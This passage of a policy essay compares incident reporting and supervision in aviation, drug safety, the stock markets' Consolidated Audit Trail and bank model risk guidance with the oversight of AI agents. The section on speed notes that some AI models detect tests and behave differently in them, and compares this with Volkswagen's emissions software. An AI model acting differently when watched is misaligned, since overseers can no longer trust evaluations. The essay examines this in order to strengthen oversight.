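| November 2017 | The exchanges miss their first reporting deadline |
| September 2021 | FINRA switches off the older system it had used for share orders |
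| July 2024 | The exchanges and FINRA report that the CAT is fully in operation |

The exchanges asked for more time in 2017, and the SEC's chairman refused. They then missed the new deadlines they had set themselves, according to ThinkAdvisor's *FINRA, Exchanges Set New CAT Schedule After Missing Deadline* (2018). The trade journalist Rob Daly reported that in January 2017 they had chosen a company called Thesys to build the audit trail and later replaced it with FINRA. Building the system has cost over $500 million, according to Accounting Today's *SEC reduces cost of consolidated audit trail*.

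Running costs also grew far beyond the SEC's 2016 forecast of about $55.8 million a year. The first budget for 2025 was more than $248 million. The figures in the SEC's *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026) suggest that the main mistake was underestimating volume. The plan assumed about 14.6 trillion records a year, but the CAT received 154 trillion events in 2024. If the two counts are comparable, volume was more than ten times the forecast, and the cost per million was about $1.60 instead of the planned $3.80.

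The number of AI agents and the length of their tasks are at least as hard to predict as the number of share orders, so a budget for storing AI traces should include what the company will stop recording if the volume grows tenfold.

Privacy was also a long-running dispute. The original design put customers' names, addresses and social security numbers in a database that thousands of regulatory staff might use. The SEC dropped the social security numbers, birth dates and account numbers in 2020 and the names and addresses of American individuals in 2025. In January 2026, it also allowed the operators to delete the old customer details. The CAT can still follow one customer across several brokers by using a code, and an investigator who needs the name asks the broker for it. SIFMA, the securities industry's association, welcomed the change but argues in *It’s Time for the SEC to Take Direct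 Control of the CAT* that the order data remain an attractive target for hackers.

Separating names from activity would also suit AI traces, and doing this from the start is much easier than removing names from a running system after ten years of argument.

The parties also fought over who should pay. FindKnowDo's *SEC Adopts Two-Year Interim CAT Funding Model* reports that a federal appeals court struck down the funding rules in July 2025, mainly because the SEC had not properly justified letting exchanges pass costs on to brokers. Cost cuts have since reduced the 2026 budget to about $156 million, still nearly three times the original estimate.

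On 20 November 2026, the SEC proposed to take over the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT). National Law Review's *Letting the CAT in* explains that 29 exchanges and other bodies currently share ownership of the system, an arrangement the SEC believes has made it difficult to run. The SEC would use money from Congress, which it recovers through fees on the exchanges, so investors would probably still pay in the end. Brokers would report almost the same data as now. The existing rules remain in force until the SEC adopts the proposal.

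The evidence that the CAT works is modest. SEC staff used its data in their report on the wild trading in GameStop shares in early 2021, and the CAT covers the cancelled orders that the older system leaves out. The SEC concluded in November that it still needs the CAT, but the SEC is also its main user. A count of cases that investigators solved only because of the CAT would be more convincing.

The SEC approved a simpler measure much sooner, in June 2010, about five weeks after the flash crash. The new rules paused trading in a large company's shares for five minutes if the price moved by 10% within five minutes. Regulators could see that a pause might help before they fully understood the crash. AI companies can likewise build ways to stop an agent long before they agree on how to share its records.

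An AI version of the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT) would be harder to build than the original. Stock markets had a single regulator with the power to require it, and an order to buy 100 shares has the same basic parts at every broker. AI agents do thousands of different tasks, and their traces may contain medical letters as well as times and amounts. Starting with a narrow shared record for one kind of event, such as payments by agents, would be better than collecting everything.

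### Banking: models and the people who question them

Long before language models, banks used statistical models to set prices, approve loans and estimate how much they could lose. A wrong model can lead to bad decisions across a whole bank, as many did before the financial crisis of 2008. In April 2011, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued guidance (SR 11-7 at the Federal Reserve) on managing this risk. It appeared about three years after the crisis, though it drew on earlier OCC guidance. A third regulator adopted it in 2017.

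The guidance led banks to keep an inventory of their models that records each model's purpose and limitations. Someone other than the developer validates each model, normally before the bank uses it. Validators examine whether the model's theory makes sense, compare its predictions with actual outcomes, and keep checking it as customers and markets change.

The best idea in bank regulators' guidance on models is "effective challenge". The people who question a model need the expertise to find its faults, enough independence to report them, and enough influence in the bank to get the model changed. A junior analyst who reports an error in a memo that nobody reads does not provide effective challenge.

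These controls can fail, as they did at JPMorgan. In January 2012, the bank's reviewers approved a new model for measuring the risk of a large trading portfolio. The bank later found that a spreadsheet behind the model divided by the sum of two numbers instead of their average, which probably halved the measured volatility. The portfolio lost more than $6 billion that year. The bank had inventories, reviewers and the new guidance, but the traders wanted the model quickly because it produced lower risk estimates.

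There is little public evidence of how many losses the guidance prevented. When a validator stops a bad model, there is no loss to count, and supervisors keep most examination results confidential. Banks have 15 years of practice with these methods, but the public evidence is too limited to show that the methods work.

On 17 April 2026, the agencies replaced SR 11-7 with the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which they expect to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The new guidance keeps inventories, validation and effective challenge. It also calls for banks to consider risks that arise when several models share features such as data or assumptions. But it is not enforceable, and the agencies say a bank will not face supervisory criticism just for not following it.

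The guidance excludes generative and agentic AI, which the agencies call "novel and rapidly evolving". It therefore covers a traditional credit score but not a loan agent based on a language model. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell points out that banks still have to manage the excluded systems under their general duties. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that announced the change, says the agencies planned to ask for information about banks' use of AI.

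Harker (2026), in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI*, argued that bank examiners could apply some of their existing tools to AI. In October, regulators were asking banks how they limit their AI agents, whether they can audit an agent's decisions and how they would shut one down, according to Khaleej Times' *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026).

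The OCC partly filled the gap on 4 November with a framework for examiners, which creates no new requirements for banks. The OCC (2026) calls the framework a "living document" and plans to update it regularly. Examiners look at what an agent may do and what would happen if it failed, and pay less attention to how sophisticated it is. A simple program that can make payments may therefore need closer supervision than an advanced model that only drafts internal memos. The considerations also include records that let a bank reconstruct an AI system's important actions, according to National Law Review's *OCC's New AI Supervisory Framework*.

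Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026) identifies validation at a single point in time as the part of the old approach that carries over least well. Validators traditionally examined a finished model, but agents vary and drift, so one that a bank validated in March may behave quite differently in April.

Comparing predictions with outcomes is also harder for some decisions. A bank finds out within a few years whether the people it lent to repaid their loans, but it never learns whether those it rejected would have. Traditional credit models have the same weakness, and banks have used them for decades without fully solving the problem.

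Inventories and effective challenge transfer much better. A complete inventory would have helped OpenAI notice the gap in its monitoring. Someone with the authority to insist on an explanation might have changed the responders' decision in June to let a test continue.

### Which conditions AI meets

The four industries' systems depended on conditions that helped people compare failures, trace them to a product and report them safely. The table compares AI agents with each industry.

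| Condition | Aviation | Medicines | Stock markets | Bank models | AI agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparable events | Yes; standard types of accident and near miss | Mostly; a shared vocabulary for reactions | Yes; orders have standard parts | Partly; loans go bad in similar ways | Rarely; definitions of an incident differ |
| Stable products | Yes; aircraft types fly for decades | Yes; the active ingredient stays the same | Partly; trading software changes, orders less so | Mostly; banks revise models at intervals | No; a model or its instructions can change overnight |
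| Identifiable versions | Yes; each aircraft has its own history | Usually; brand and batch | Yes; linked order identifiers | Yes, if the inventory is accurate | Possible, but companies don't always record the exact version |
| Protected reporters | Yes; NASA's system and limited immunity | Mostly; doctors report someone else's product | Less important; reporting is compulsory | Partly; validators work for the bank | Patchy; a few new laws |
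| Independent body | Yes; the NTSB and NASA | Yes; medicines regulators | Partly; the exchanges own the system | Yes; bank supervisors | Partly; developers choose most of their evaluators |
| Known exposure | Yes; flights and hours | Often missing from reports | Yes; every order | Yes; number and size of loans | Companies can count tasks but seldom publish the totals |

Most of the gaps in the last column are matters of choice, and only the lack of stable products comes from the technology itself. Companies could record exact versions and publish task counts within months, and a legislature could protect people who report incidents and give an independent body the power to demand records. Agreeing on which events count as comparable would take longer, but drug regulators also had to create a shared vocabulary.

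Reporting offices also tended to start sooner than shared databases. NASA needed forms, analysts and an agreement with the FAA, and started within 16 months. Britain's Yellow Cards took about two and a half years. The CAT took 14 years because competing companies had to connect their computers and share the cost. Four industries are too few to prove a rule, but they suggest setting up a reporting office first and a shared database later.

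### Speed, and systems that react to being watched

One good argument against these comparisons is that AI changes too quickly. The median time from the first report of a drug reaction to a withdrawal was six years, and in that time a developer might replace an AI model a dozen times. In *An FDA for AI?*, Carpenter and Ezell (2024) asked whether governments could approve frontier models as they approve medicines. They found a weak fit in several places, including the difficulty of defining the product and deep uncertainty about what harm it might do. They studied approval before release, but people monitoring deployed systems also have to identify which product a report is about.

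The other argument against carrying over earlier methods is that AI systems may react to being watched. Metal cracks at the same rate whether or not the aircraft has a flight recorder, and a drug has the same effect whether or not a doctor reports side effects to the UK's Yellow Card scheme. Some AI models can detect tests and behave differently in them, so a method that worked on aircraft could give false reassurance about AI.

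The second argument is weaker against lessons from markets and banks than against lessons from aviation, because traders and bankers have always adapted to their supervisors. Machines have also been built to behave differently under test. From about 2009, Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that recognised laboratory emissions tests and reduced pollution during them. Researchers exposed the difference by measuring the cars' exhaust on ordinary roads, and the EU later added road tests to its rules. Volkswagen's engineers wrote that software deliberately, whereas an AI model may learn such behaviour in training without anyone intending it. Developers can still compare a model's behaviour in tests with its behaviour in normal use, as OpenAI has started to do. This will work less well if models also learn to recognise when their normal use is being monitored.

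Slowness is a serious problem for a reporting system that waits for evidence to build up in one place. Suppose a fault affects one task in 100,000 and people report one case in 20, so that on average there is one report for every two million tasks. A bank whose agent handles 2,000 applications a week would need about 58 years to collect three reports, the minimum that Evans and colleagues used for a drug. If 1,000 companies of that size use the same model and send their reports to one office, the office will have three in about three weeks. A fault in a shared model is dangerous because it can affect many companies at once, but those companies can also find it together while that version is still in use.

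Some institutions built to oversee earlier technologies can carry over to AI even if their tools are unsuitable. AI investigators have no use for the metal-foil recorders once fitted to aircraft, and the proportional reporting ratio of 2 used as a threshold in drug safety monitoring may be wrong for chatbots. But investigators would benefit from the power to demand records and publish findings, as the US National Transportation Safety Board can. Employees of AI companies would benefit from being able to report problems to a body that cannot punish them, as aviation workers can with NASA. Both arrangements can work even if models often change, provided each report identifies the exact version.
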